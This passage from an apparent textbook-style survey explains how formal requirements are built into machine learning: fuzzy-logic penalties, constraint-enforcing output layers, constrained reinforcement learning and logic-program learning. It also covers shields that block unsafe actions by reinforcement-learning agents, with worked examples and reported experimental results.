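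Deciding what counts as correct is easier when somebody has already written down what a program should do. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. That is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

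## Constraints built into training and model outputs

Testing and proof examine a system that is already trained. Engineers can also use a requirement earlier if it is written as a formula. Giunchiglia argues in *Can Requirements Make Machine Learning Safer?* (2026) that requirements should shape what a model learns and produces, as well as how people evaluate it afterwards.

There are two main ways to build a rule into a neural network. A constrained loss adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises when the network breaks the rule. This may improve the network, but it guarantees nothing about any particular answer. A constrained output layer corrects the network's answer before it leaves the model, which guarantees that every answer obeys the rule, though not that the answer is right.

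### A rule as a penalty

A network that labels images can break the rule that a traffic light can't be both red and green. It gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and outputs every label whose score is above a threshold, say 0.5, so if red gets 0.9 and green gets 0.6, it outputs both. A penalty that only counted violations would be useless for training, because the count doesn't change when the score for green falls from 0.60 to 0.59. The penalty has to fall slightly whenever the scores improve slightly.

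Fuzzy logic provides one by letting statements be partly true. A t-norm is a function that calculates how true "a and b" is from the truth values of a and b, and "not a" has the value 1 − a. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, compare the three most common t-norms. They score the traffic light as follows:

| T-norm | Value of "a and b" | "red and green" | "not (red and green)" |
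|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | ab | 0.54 | 0.46 |

All three make the rule roughly half true, but they train the network differently. The Gödel value depends only on the lower score, so training lowers green and leaves red alone. With Łukasiewicz, training pushes both scores down equally. With the product, it pushes both down but green harder, because the slope is 0.9 for green and 0.6 for red.

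For a whole set of rules, the term added to the ordinary loss is

$$L_\Pi = \alpha \sum_i \big(1 - t(r_i)\big)$$

where $t(r_i)$ is the truth value of rule $i$ and $\alpha$ sets how much the rules matter.

A low penalty doesn't mean the model obeys the rule. If red and green both get 0.51, the Łukasiewicz penalty is only 0.02, but the model still outputs both labels. Training also trades the penalty off against the ordinary loss, so it can leave violations in place when removing them would raise the ordinary loss too much. Even if the penalty fell to zero on every training image, nothing in the finished network would check the rule on a new image.

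The network can also lower the penalty in an unintended way. Stoian and colleagues use a toy rule that anything moving is a car, which is equivalent to "not moving, or car". Suppose the network assigns 0.7 to "moving" and 0.1 to "car". In the Gödel version, the rule's truth value is the larger of 0.3 and 0.1, so the penalty pushes "moving" down, even if the object really is a moving car. The ordinary loss counteracts this on labelled images, but nothing does on unlabelled ones.

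### Road scenes with 243 rules

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) tried both penalties and corrections on the same problem in *ROAD-R*. They started from 22 videos of road scenes, each about eight minutes long, in which people had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights. Each box has some of 41 labels for agents ("pedestrian"), actions ("brake") and locations ("pavement"). They added the 243 requirements that the six video models described earlier often broke.

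Of the 243 requirements, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together. Others link actions to agents, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The 41 labels can be combined in about 2.2 trillion ways, and the requirements permit 4,985,868 of them, or roughly one in 440,000. Every human annotation obeys all the requirements, partly because the team dropped rules that labelling errors had broken. The requirements describe what a scene can contain rather than how anyone in it should behave. For example, the team left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", since pedestrians often don't.

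The six models' violation rate rises from about 90% to 99% as the threshold goes from 0.1 to 0.9, but many of these violations may come from missing labels rather than contradictory ones. A prediction with no labels breaks two rules, because each box needs an agent and nearly every agent needs a location, and most predictions broke about two rules. Still, every model labelled at least one traffic light both red and green.

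The penalty alone did not significantly reduce the number of predictions with violations, even with $\alpha$ at 100. To remove the violations, Giunchiglia and colleagues passed each prediction to a MaxSAT solver, which had to satisfy all 243 rules (the hard constraints) while changing as few as possible of the model's 41 decisions (the soft constraints). Finding the best correction is NP-complete, but here it took at most a few milliseconds.

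The team first applied the same penalty to every changed label, which made all six models less accurate. In the traffic light example, removing red would carry the same penalty as removing green, although the network is more confident in red. The team then weighted each label by the network's confidence and by how reliable the model usually is on that label. If the model is equally reliable on both colours, removing green now carries a smaller penalty than removing red (0.6 versus 0.9).

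The table shows the best model, a recurrent network called RCGRU. Mean average precision is a score out of 100 for how well a model finds and labels objects. Here a detection counts only if the predicted and true boxes share at least half of the area they cover together.

| Version of RCGRU | Mean average precision | Can output break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| No use of the rules | 30.78 | yes |
| Penalty (Łukasiewicz) | 31.78 | yes |
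| Correction with the fewest changes | 30.56 | no |
| Weighted correction | 30.78 | no |
| Penalty and weighted correction | 31.81 | no |

The correction produced all of the compliance, but nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the penalty. That gain is small and depends on the t-norm. The Gödel penalty lowered the same model's score to 29.57.

Penalties seem to help more when labels are scarce. In later work on the same videos, Stoian and colleagues used them to raise the score from 26.81 to 30.76 when training on a fifth of the labels, but only from 33.39 to 34.42 when training on all of them. The usual calculation stores a number for every combination of box, rule and label, which they estimated would need over 100 gigabytes of memory. Since the longest rule mentions only 15 labels, most of those numbers are zero, and leaving out the zeros reduced the requirement to below 25 gigabytes.

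A corrected prediction can still be dangerous. If a light is red but the network gives green a score of 0.9 and red 0.6, the smallest correction is to remove red. The result satisfies all the rules about colours, but a car that relies on it may drive through a red light.

### Output layers for labels

In ROAD-R, the solver ran after the network had produced its output, so training couldn't account for the corrections. An output layer can be part of the network during training if its operations are differentiable.

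Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, present a software package that adds such a layer to networks written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. The engineer supplies the number of outputs and a file of rules. If the four outputs mean "red", "yellow", "green" and "traffic light", in that order, the file could be:

```
y_0 or y_1 or y_2 or not y_3
not y_0 or not y_1
not y_0 or not y_2
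not y_1 or not y_2
```

The first line requires every traffic light to have a colour, and the others forbid two colours at once. The layer enforces whatever the file contains, including mistakes. In Britain, for example, lights show red and amber together just before they turn green, so the second line would be wrong there.

An engineer can add the layer to a trained model or include it in training. When Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues included it in training, average scores rose from 0.225 to 0.241 for predicting gene function, from 0.288 to 0.303 for the road scenes, and from 0.430 to 0.458 for generating synthetic tables.

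*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a newer layer for choices among several options, such as the colour of a shape. Suppose a rule requires yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3, another colour 0.5 and a third 0.2. The layer averages the first two scores and puts yellow just ahead, giving 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. When there are several choices, it makes them in a fixed order and allows only options that leave some permitted option for every later choice. It identifies these options in advance, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of choices that the rules link.

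In one test, a network receives a map from the game Warcraft II and must output the lowest-weight path from one corner to the opposite one. On 30-by-30-square maps, a plain network produced a connected path to the goal 6.4% of the time, while a network with CASPER always did. But only 12.1% of the CASPER paths had the lowest weight, compared with 5.1% for the plain network, so an answer can satisfy every constraint and still be far from the best one.

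Konathala and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned the constraints itself. On smaller maps, the full method found the minimum-cost path 78.7% of the time. Adding the layer only after training did almost as well, at 78.3%. Training with the layer and then removing it gave 57.8%, slightly less than the 59.7% of a network that had never had it, so in this task, at least, the layer is still needed after training.

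### Output layers for numbers

The permitted values of a speed, distance or dose often have gaps between them. Suppose a bed is parked in the middle of a wide corridor, so the robot's distance from the left wall must be either at most 0.6 metres or at least 1.8. Both 0.5 and 1.9 are safe, but at their average, 1.2, the robot would hit the bed. A list of linear inequalities that must all hold can't describe such a gap, because it always permits everything between two permitted points, so the rule must join inequalities with "or".

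*Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) introduced the first neural network layer that can enforce any constraint combining linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". If only one number needs correcting, the layer moves it to the nearest permitted value. For example, if the network puts a robot 1.1 metres from a wall and the nearest permitted distance is 0.6 metres, the layer changes the output to 0.6.

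With several numbers, the layer corrects them one at a time, and must make sure that the early ones leave room for the later ones. In one of their examples, $x_5$ must be at least $x_1$ and at most $x_4$, and if it is greater than $x_2$ it must also be at least $x_3$. Before it gets to $x_5$, the layer has to ensure that

$$x_1 \le x_4 \quad\text{and}\quad (x_1 \le x_2 \;\text{ or }\; x_3 \le x_4)$$

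If the first condition fails, no value can satisfy both the lower and upper limits. If the second fails, every value from $x_1$ upwards is greater than $x_2$, so $x_5$ would have to be at least $x_3$, which is above the upper limit. A program derives these hidden conditions before training, although there can be very many.

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer on models that generate synthetic tables, such as patient records in which the highest haemoglobin reading must not be below the lowest. Without the layer, more than half of the generated rows broke a rule in 13 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, and in five of them every row did. The layer removed all the violations. The synthetic data also became more useful for training other models, whose F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) rose by up to 21.4%.

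Correcting numbers one at a time makes the result depend on the order of correction. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) instead moves all the numbers together to the nearest permitted point. Its rules can also depend on the input, so a speed limit could apply only when someone is near the robot. Pal and Li prove that the output always obeys the active rules, but the method has to consider every combination of alternatives, which means 1,024 combinations for ten active rules with two alternatives each. A version that needs less computation treats each rule separately, but it can return points that break the rules.

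Some models output a probability distribution instead of a single answer. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, set the probability of every forbidden point to zero and rescale the rest:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[y \models \varphi]}{\int q(y' \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[y' \models \varphi]\,dy'}$$

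Here $q$ is the network's distribution, $\varphi$ is the constraint, and $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the point satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. The integral is hard to compute, so the method restricts $q$ to polynomials, which a program can integrate exactly, and does most of the computation once before training.

One test of the new layer used drone videos of a university campus, where the task was to predict where pedestrians, cyclists and cars would go next. Areas that nobody could enter were marked by hand. Ordinary networks put between 14% and 21% of the probability in those areas, and an earlier logic-based method put 36% to 49% there. The new layer put none there and also fitted the real paths better. However, the constraint applies to a forecast of what other people will do, so if someone climbs over a barrier, the model will have given that a probability of exactly zero.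 This is dangerous in a system meant to avoid hitting people. A hard constraint is safer on the robot's own planned path than on such a forecast.

The constraints so far are all linear. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025), in *ENFORCE*, handle curved ones by repeated approximation. Their layer replaces the curve with its tangent near the current prediction, moves the prediction to the closest point on the tangent, and repeats this until the error is below a set tolerance. In a small test, they trained networks on 100 points from two functions linked by an equation:

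| Network | Average prediction error | Average deviation from the equation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.339% | 1.47% | 17.13% |
| With a penalty | 0.944% | 1.55% | 7.77% |
| With the layer | 0.060% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The penalty halved the worst deviation but did not reduce the average, and it made the predictions less accurate. Unlike with CASPER, the network trained with the layer still did better than the plain network after the layer was removed. But the guarantee is weaker than for linear constraints because it holds only if the network's initial guess is close enough to the curve. A bad guess may leave a violation that the layer can't repair.

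### Costs in reinforcement learning

These layers check one answer at a time, but a reinforcement learner can break a rule through a series of individually harmless actions. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of dithering, defined as moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. A delivery robot that did this in a doorway would delay people trying to get through.

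Their method starts from a standard form of constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward while keeping an expected cost within a limit:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The cost comes from an automaton like the one for the grace rule. At each step, a translation function turns what happened into an input symbol for the automaton, such as "left" or "right", and each automaton state has a cost. After "left, right, left", the automaton is in a state that is one move from a violation. The agent also receives the automaton's state as an input, because its other inputs may not show what it did three moves ago.

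If only violations cost anything, the agent gets no warning as it approaches one. Quint and colleagues therefore give each automaton state $q$ a potential that rises as a violation gets closer:

$$\Phi(q) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{E[t_v(q)]/t_{base}}$$

Here $E[t_v(q)]$ is the average number of steps from $q$ to the next violation, estimated from earlier runs, and $t_{base}$ is a baseline. With a baseline of 40 steps, a state typically 40 steps from a violation has a potential of 0.5, and one 10 steps away has 0.84. Moving from the first state to the second gives the agent a penalty proportional to the difference, 0.34, and moving back cancels it (ignoring a small discount for time).

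Agents received the automaton's state as an extra input in tests on 12 simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. With this input, they accumulated less cost during training in 11 tasks and had fewer violations by the end in nine. On one pushing task, violations fell from about 50% of an unconstrained agent's number to 4%, but on one button-pressing task they rose from 1% to 15%. The limit $d$ was 25 and applied to the average, so an agent could meet it and still hit hazards regularly.

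For a limit of zero, Quint and colleagues let the automaton look one step ahead. If the agent's preferred action would cause a violation, the automaton tries the next best one, which makes it a simple shield. This removed all violations in three Atari games, where a permitted action always existed. But when they used the shield in training and then switched it off, violations came back. In Space Invaders, the agent broke a rule against four consecutive moves in the same direction 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 for an agent that had never had the constraint. The two agents' settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but the shielded agent hadn't learned to avoid violations by itself.

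### Learning a logic program

A neural network needs an extra penalty or layer to enforce a rule because it stores what it learns as numerical weights. In inductive logic programming (ILP), the learned model is a logic program. ILP represents data as logical rules and learns relations, whereas most machine learning represents data as lists of numbers and learns functions (Cropper, 2021).

Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, ask whether this makes such systems safer than neural networks. An ILP problem consists of background knowledge $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples. The learner looks for a program $M$ that accounts for the examples. They define two kinds of consistency:

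- $M$ is weakly consistent if $B \wedge M \not\models \text{False}$, which means that the background knowledge and the model don't lead to a contradiction.
- $M$ is strongly consistent if $B \wedge M \wedge E^+ \not\models \text{False}$, which means that they still don't when the positive examples are added.

To impose a constraint, the engineer adds it to $B$. For the delivery robot, $B$ might be:

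```
corridor(a). corridor(b). wide(a).
bed(b).
:- may_enter(C), bed(C).
```

Suppose the only positive example is may_enter(a), and the learner considers two programs:

```
may_enter(C) :- corridor(C).
may_enter(C) :- wide(C).
```

Both programs explain the example, but the first also implies may_enter(b), which contradicts the constraint because there is a bed in b. A learner that returns only weakly consistent programs can't choose the first program, however well it fits the examples. The second program is weakly consistent, and stays so even if somebody mistakenly adds may_enter(b) as a positive example. But then no program can be strongly consistent, because the example itself breaks the constraint.

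The second program is still not safe. It is consistent with $B$ only because no bed is in a wide corridor. If a porter wheels one into corridor a, the program will allow the robot to follow. Leech and colleagues also describe a stricter test, which checks for entailment instead of consistency. If adding the negation of the constraint to a finished model produces a contradiction, the model entails the constraint. The rule about wide corridors fails this test. For Datalog constraints the test is often easy in practice, and an engineer can repair a bad model by adding or removing a rule. The engineer should also leave the constraint in the program that the robot runs, so that a new bed in corridor a produces a contradiction before the robot can hit it.

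Even the weaker guarantee requires an exact learner, and many ILP systems aren't exact. Systems that tolerate noisy examples treat a requirement expressed through examples as a preference they can override, since any example might be an error. Probabilistic ILP systems can violate even weak consistency. Some systems search only part of the space of programs and may miss one that satisfies all the requirements.

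The larger problem is that ILP needs data that is already symbolic. It can learn from bed(b), but not from a camera image of the bed. Leech and colleagues add that some requirements, including human values, are hard to write in logic at all. They also found that ILP was far behind neural networks on almost all tasks, including some where it had once done well, such as predicting protein structure. This may be partly because few people work on ILP, since they counted only about 130 researchers worldwide. Combining the two approaches doesn't obviously help, because the combinations they looked at tended to lose the properties that make ILP attractive.

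One proposal is to use inductive logic programming (ILP) to write the constraints. People who can't define safe behaviour may still be able to give examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. An ILP system could turn these examples into a short list of rules for people to read and correct. Engineers could then impose the corrected rules on a more capable learner.

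## Shields that block unsafe actions in reinforcement learning

A shield blocks or replaces a reinforcement learner's unsafe actions, so engineers can impose rules on the learner without understanding its network. The one-step shield that Quint and colleagues used in Atari games worked because a permitted action always existed.

A shield that looked only one step ahead would let a heavy robot approach a corridor too fast to stop before it, and would then have no safe action left to offer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Much of the software that enforces rules on ordinary programs intervenes only when a program is about to break one. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) warn that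 this may be too late for a learning system.

### How to build a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield before training starts:

1. Translate the rule from linear temporal logic into a safety automaton, like the one for the grace rule.
2. Write an abstract model of the environment. This is a second automaton, which must allow everything the real environment can do but can leave out whatever has no bearing on the rule.
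3. Combine the two into a safety game, in which each state is a pair of an automaton state and a model state. One player picks the controller's actions and an opponent picks everything else that happens. The controller's player loses if the safety automaton ever reaches "violation".
4. Find the winning region, which is the set of states from which the controller's player can avoid losing forever, whatever the opponent does.
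5. In each of these states, allow exactly those actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. One to two litres flow in per second when the inlet valve is open, and up to one litre per second flows out whether it is open or closed. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield is computed from a game with 602 states, and it prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres and nobody drew any water, three seconds at two litres per second would fill the tank.

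Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that it restricts the learner as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, no later choice could rule out a violation after that action.

### A game with five states

Suppose someone is moving a bed in corridor b throughout, and the robot is in one of these states:

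- far: some distance from the doorway and moving slowly;
- fast: closer to the doorway and moving fast;
- late: just short of the doorway and still moving fast;
- waiting: stopped at the doorway;
- inside: in the corridor with the bed, which breaks the rule.

The robot has two possible actions in each state outside the corridor. The opponent decides at every step whether the floor is dry or wet.

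| State | Action | Next state if dry | Next state if wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | creep | waiting | waiting |
| far | sprint | fast | fast |
| fast | brake | waiting | late |
| fast | sprint | late | late |
| late | brake | waiting | inside |
| late | sprint | inside | inside |
| waiting | stay | waiting | waiting |
| waiting | creep | inside | inside |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review article, describes how to find the winning region by working backwards. The search starts with a list of the unsafe states. It then adds every dangerous state, meaning one from which the opponent can move the game into a state already on the list, whichever action the robot takes.

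1. The list starts with "inside".
2. "Late" joins it, because sprinting leads inside and so does braking on a wet floor.
3. "Fast" joins it, because sprinting leads to "late" and so does braking on a wet floor.
4. "Far" stays off the list because the robot can creep, and "waiting" because it can stay. The search is finished.

The winning region therefore consists of "far" and "waiting". The shield allows only "creep" in "far" and only "stay" in "waiting". It blocks sprinting from "far" even though the robot would need two more actions to enter the corridor.

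### Filtering before or after the learner chooses

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. In "far", a pre-shield would offer the robot only "creep", while a post-shield would let the network choose "sprint" but send "creep" to the wheels instead.

Pre-shields require a learning algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions, and several popular algorithms have versions that can. Post-shields work with any algorithm, and even with a trained controller that won't be retrained. But they complicate the learner's feedback, because if the network chooses "sprint" and the shield substitutes "creep", it isn't obvious which action should get credit for the result.

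Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to update the learner when the shield makes a robot creep instead of sprint. The learner can record a penalty for "sprint", or it can credit "sprint" with the reward that creeping earned. If sprinting gets the credit, the network may learn to choose it at every doorway, since it always seems to turn out well. Even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. The review article recommends crediting the action that the robot carried out.

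A post-shield can also interfere less if the learner ranks its preferred actions, because the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe action instead of an arbitrary safe one.

### Shields that accept some risk

The shield in the example assumes that the floor will be wet at the worst possible moment. In some environments no action is safe under such assumptions, and then no shield of this kind exists. A probabilistic shield allows actions whose risk is low enough. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ as

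$$risk(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{min}(s', h-1)$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and $h$ is the number of steps that the shield looks ahead. $p_{min}(s', h-1)$ is the lowest chance of a violation that any policy could achieve from $s'$ over the remaining $h-1$ steps. The risk of an action is therefore the chance of a violation within $h$ steps if the robot behaves as safely as possible after taking it. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky one.

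Suppose the floor is wet 10% of the time, independently at each step. Braking in "late" then has a risk of 0.1. Braking in "fast" fails only if the floor is wet twice in a row, so its risk is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield works like this:

| State | Action | Risk | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | creep | 0 | yes |
| far | sprint | 0.01 | yes |
| fast | brake | 0.01 | yes |
| fast | sprint | 0.1 | no |
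| late | brake | 0.1 | yes, as the least risky action |
| late | sprint | 1 | no |
| waiting | stay | 0 | yes |
| waiting | creep | 1 | no |

The robot may now sprint from "far", as long as it brakes at the next step. But the threshold applies to each decision separately, and the shield doesn't track the risks the robot has already taken. If the robot sprints towards 100 such doorways, it will probably end up in a corridor with a bed at least once. The review article acknowledges this problem but still prefers shields that don't track past risks. Shields that do track them tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they may block an action because of an earlier risk that caused no harm.

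*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. With its $\delta$ at 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest. This threshold always allows at least one action, even where every action is risky, but it can be strict where a perfectly safe action exists. In "far", creeping has no risk, so the threshold would block sprinting at any $\delta$ above zero.

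### Experiments from 2017 to 2026

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The shielded agents followed their rules and in most cases learned faster than unshielded ones, though not in Seaquest.

Jansen and colleagues tested probabilistic shields on Pac-Man, where the agent must collect dots without being caught by ghosts. These are the results from 300 training games on each maze:

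| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield looked ten steps ahead, too few to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the agent. It still protected the agent often enough to raise the score in every maze.

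Shields have seen little use in reinforcement learning, which Pranger and Könighofer attribute partly to a lack of convenient software. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes a shield from a model and a property such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, which denotes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The library then adds the shield to a standard training program. Pranger and Könighofer also provide a set of grid worlds, MiniGridSafe, and a program that writes the model for each one.

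In the first of two experiments, each averaged over five training runs, the agent has to reach a goal beside lava. On sloping, slippery tiles, it has a 10% chance of sliding in the direction of the slope. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. Agents with a shield threshold of 0.01 or 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times. The unshielded agent also ended with a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

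In the second experiment, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent and lost 0.01 reward for every step it took. The threshold was zero, and the shield assumed that the opponent always made the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low.

These conditions favour the shield. The program generates the model from the grid world, so the two match exactly, but nobody could guarantee an exact match for a hospital. The comparison of learning speeds is also somewhat uneven, because the shield gives its agent knowledge that the unshielded agent has to learn by trial and error.

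A risk threshold of zero can reduce the reward an agent receives. In the review article's example, a drone delivers a package among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind pushes it off course. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. With a threshold of zero, it had to fly around them and received less reward. The drones that could take some risk also learned faster than both the unshielded drone and the zero-threshold drone.

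### Shields written as logic programs

The shields so far need a model of how the whole game unfolds. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use a short program in ProbLog, the logic-programming language with probabilities. In simplified form, a program for a car might be:

```
0.8::obstacle.
0.5::accelerate; 0.5::brake.
0.9::crash :- obstacle, accelerate.
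safe :- not crash.
```

A neural network that reads the car's sensors estimates an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead. The learner's policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability. If the car accelerates with an obstacle ahead, it crashes 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$, and braking is always safe.

Instead of blocking actions, the shield changes how often the policy $\pi$ chooses them:

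$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(safe \mid s,a)}{P_\pi(safe \mid s)}\;\pi(a \mid s)$$

The denominator is the chance that the original policy acts safely, here $0.5 \times 0.28 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.64$. The shielded policy accelerates with probability $0.5 \times 0.28 / 0.64 \approx 0.22$ and brakes with probability 0.78. The shield therefore raises the chance of acting safely from 64% to about 84%.

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, but it may not be much safer. If the original policy would accelerate 99% of the time, the formula reduces this only to about 97%. Training therefore also includes a penalty, $-\log P_{\pi^+}(safe \mid s)$, which pushes the learner towards safer policies. The whole calculation is differentiable, so the policy can be trained with the shield's effect included.

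Experiments on two collecting games and a car-racing game compared agents using a ProbLog shield with unshielded agents and with agents using a shield that rejects unsafe actions. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, with five repetitions. With noisy sensors, the ProbLog agents had 51.3% fewer violations than the unshielded agents and 24.5% fewer than those with the rejecting shield, and they earned slightly more reward than either. The rejecting shield has to round each sensor reading to yes or no, so it treats a 40% chance of fire as no fire.

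In car racing, the rejecting shield led to 18% more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass beside the track but didn't account for the car's inertia, so the shield had the same weakness as a one-step check on a fast robot. ProbLog shields can look further ahead, but the cost rises steeply:

| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Time per evaluation | Violations (normalised) |
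|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 27.39 s | not measured |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by shielding whole manoeuvres, such as "drive to the next junction". The chance that a manoeuvre is safe is the product of the chances for its steps, so a manoeuvre with five steps that are each 95% safe is about 77% safe. The steps a manoeuvre will involve aren't known in advance, so a second learned model, called a critic, estimates the product from experience.

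On a simulated city map with a military zone and a school, agents that learned the critic during training committed 87% fewer violations than unshielded agents with the same manoeuvres, and 83% fewer than agents trained with a cost constraint. Agents with a pre-trained critic committed almost none. The experiment assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, and the critic's estimates do not prove that an action is safe.

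### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the engineers had left wet floors out of the robot's game, braking in "late" would always have worked in the model. The shield would have let the robot sprint until just short of the doorway, and the robot would have slid into the doorway on the first wet day. The model's probabilities can also be wrong. The risk of 0.01 for sprinting from "far" is correct only if the floor is wet or dry independently at each step. A real floor that is wet now will probably still be wet a second later, which would make the risk close to 0.1, twice the threshold.

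Alshiekh and colleagues define the game as won by the controller if the environment does something that the model rules out. This makes sense when solving the game, because nobody can plan for events outside the model, but the proof does not cover what happens after such an event.

The grounding matters just as much. In TempestPy, the user writes a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If a camera fails to detect the bed, the shield will let the robot in, as the logic program did. In the Seaquest experiment, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator's memory, which a shield in a hospital could not do.

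The model must also be small enough to analyse. A model that tracks which of 100 corridors each of 300 beds is in would need $10^{600}$ states. Jansen and colleagues reduced a Pac-Man model from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$ by leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not safety. They then analysed each ghost separately and ignored ghosts too far away to matter within ten steps. Analysing the largest maze still took about six hours on one processor core. TempestPy currently lists every state individually, so it works only for small models.

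Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that analyse only the next few steps while the agent runs. These shields suit large or changing environments, but the analysis can take arbitrarily long, so the agent must be able to stop and wait. For systems with continuous positions and speeds, no algorithm can compute the least restrictive shield in every case.

### Working with an imperfect model

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the need for a model is the main drawback of shields, but argue that it is unavoidable if what counts as a safe action depends on the environment. The model can be rough as long as it is conservative. For example, it doesn't need to include the exact friction of the floor if it allows for the longest possible skid. However, this makes the shield more restrictive. In the five-state game, the robot has to move slowly even on dry days.

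Another option is to learn the model from data. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that engineers know which moves are possible but not how likely they are. The program estimates a range for each probability and recomputes the shield as the agent gathers experience. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action, which may prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would narrow the range. An optimistic shield allows the action, but the agent may then encounter the danger while learning about it.

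In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield that uses the worst-case probabilities within the estimated ranges. It also keeps a budget for the total chance of a violation, so small risks can't build up unnoticed. They prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit. In tests on six environments, with ranges calculated at 95% confidence, their shields met the limit. Shields based on single best estimates often exceeded it when there were few samples.

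The cautious shields earned less reward until they had more data, and with too little data it was sometimes impossible to build one. The method also can't establish from data alone that something never happens. If the robot has braked 300 times without skidding, it may still skid about 1% of the time, by the rule of three. So engineers must supply either a list of possible moves or a minimum probability for any move that can occur.

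Some methods don't need an explicit model. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses the game emulator to try out the next few moves. Without a shield, the best available agents violated most of the 42 safety properties tested, and the shield made them safer overall. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned critic instead, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy.

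If nobody can estimate the probabilities, engineers can treat people and other machines as opponents that always make the worst possible move, as Pranger and Könighofer did with the patrol. The shield then works however the opponents behave, provided the model includes every move they can make. As with verification, this assumption is too strict for the hospital if a bed can appear in any corridor at any moment. If porters had to reserve a corridor a minute in advance, the model could rule out sudden arrivals, but the guarantee would depend on the porters remembering to do it.

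## Rule languages that limit what language-model agents may do

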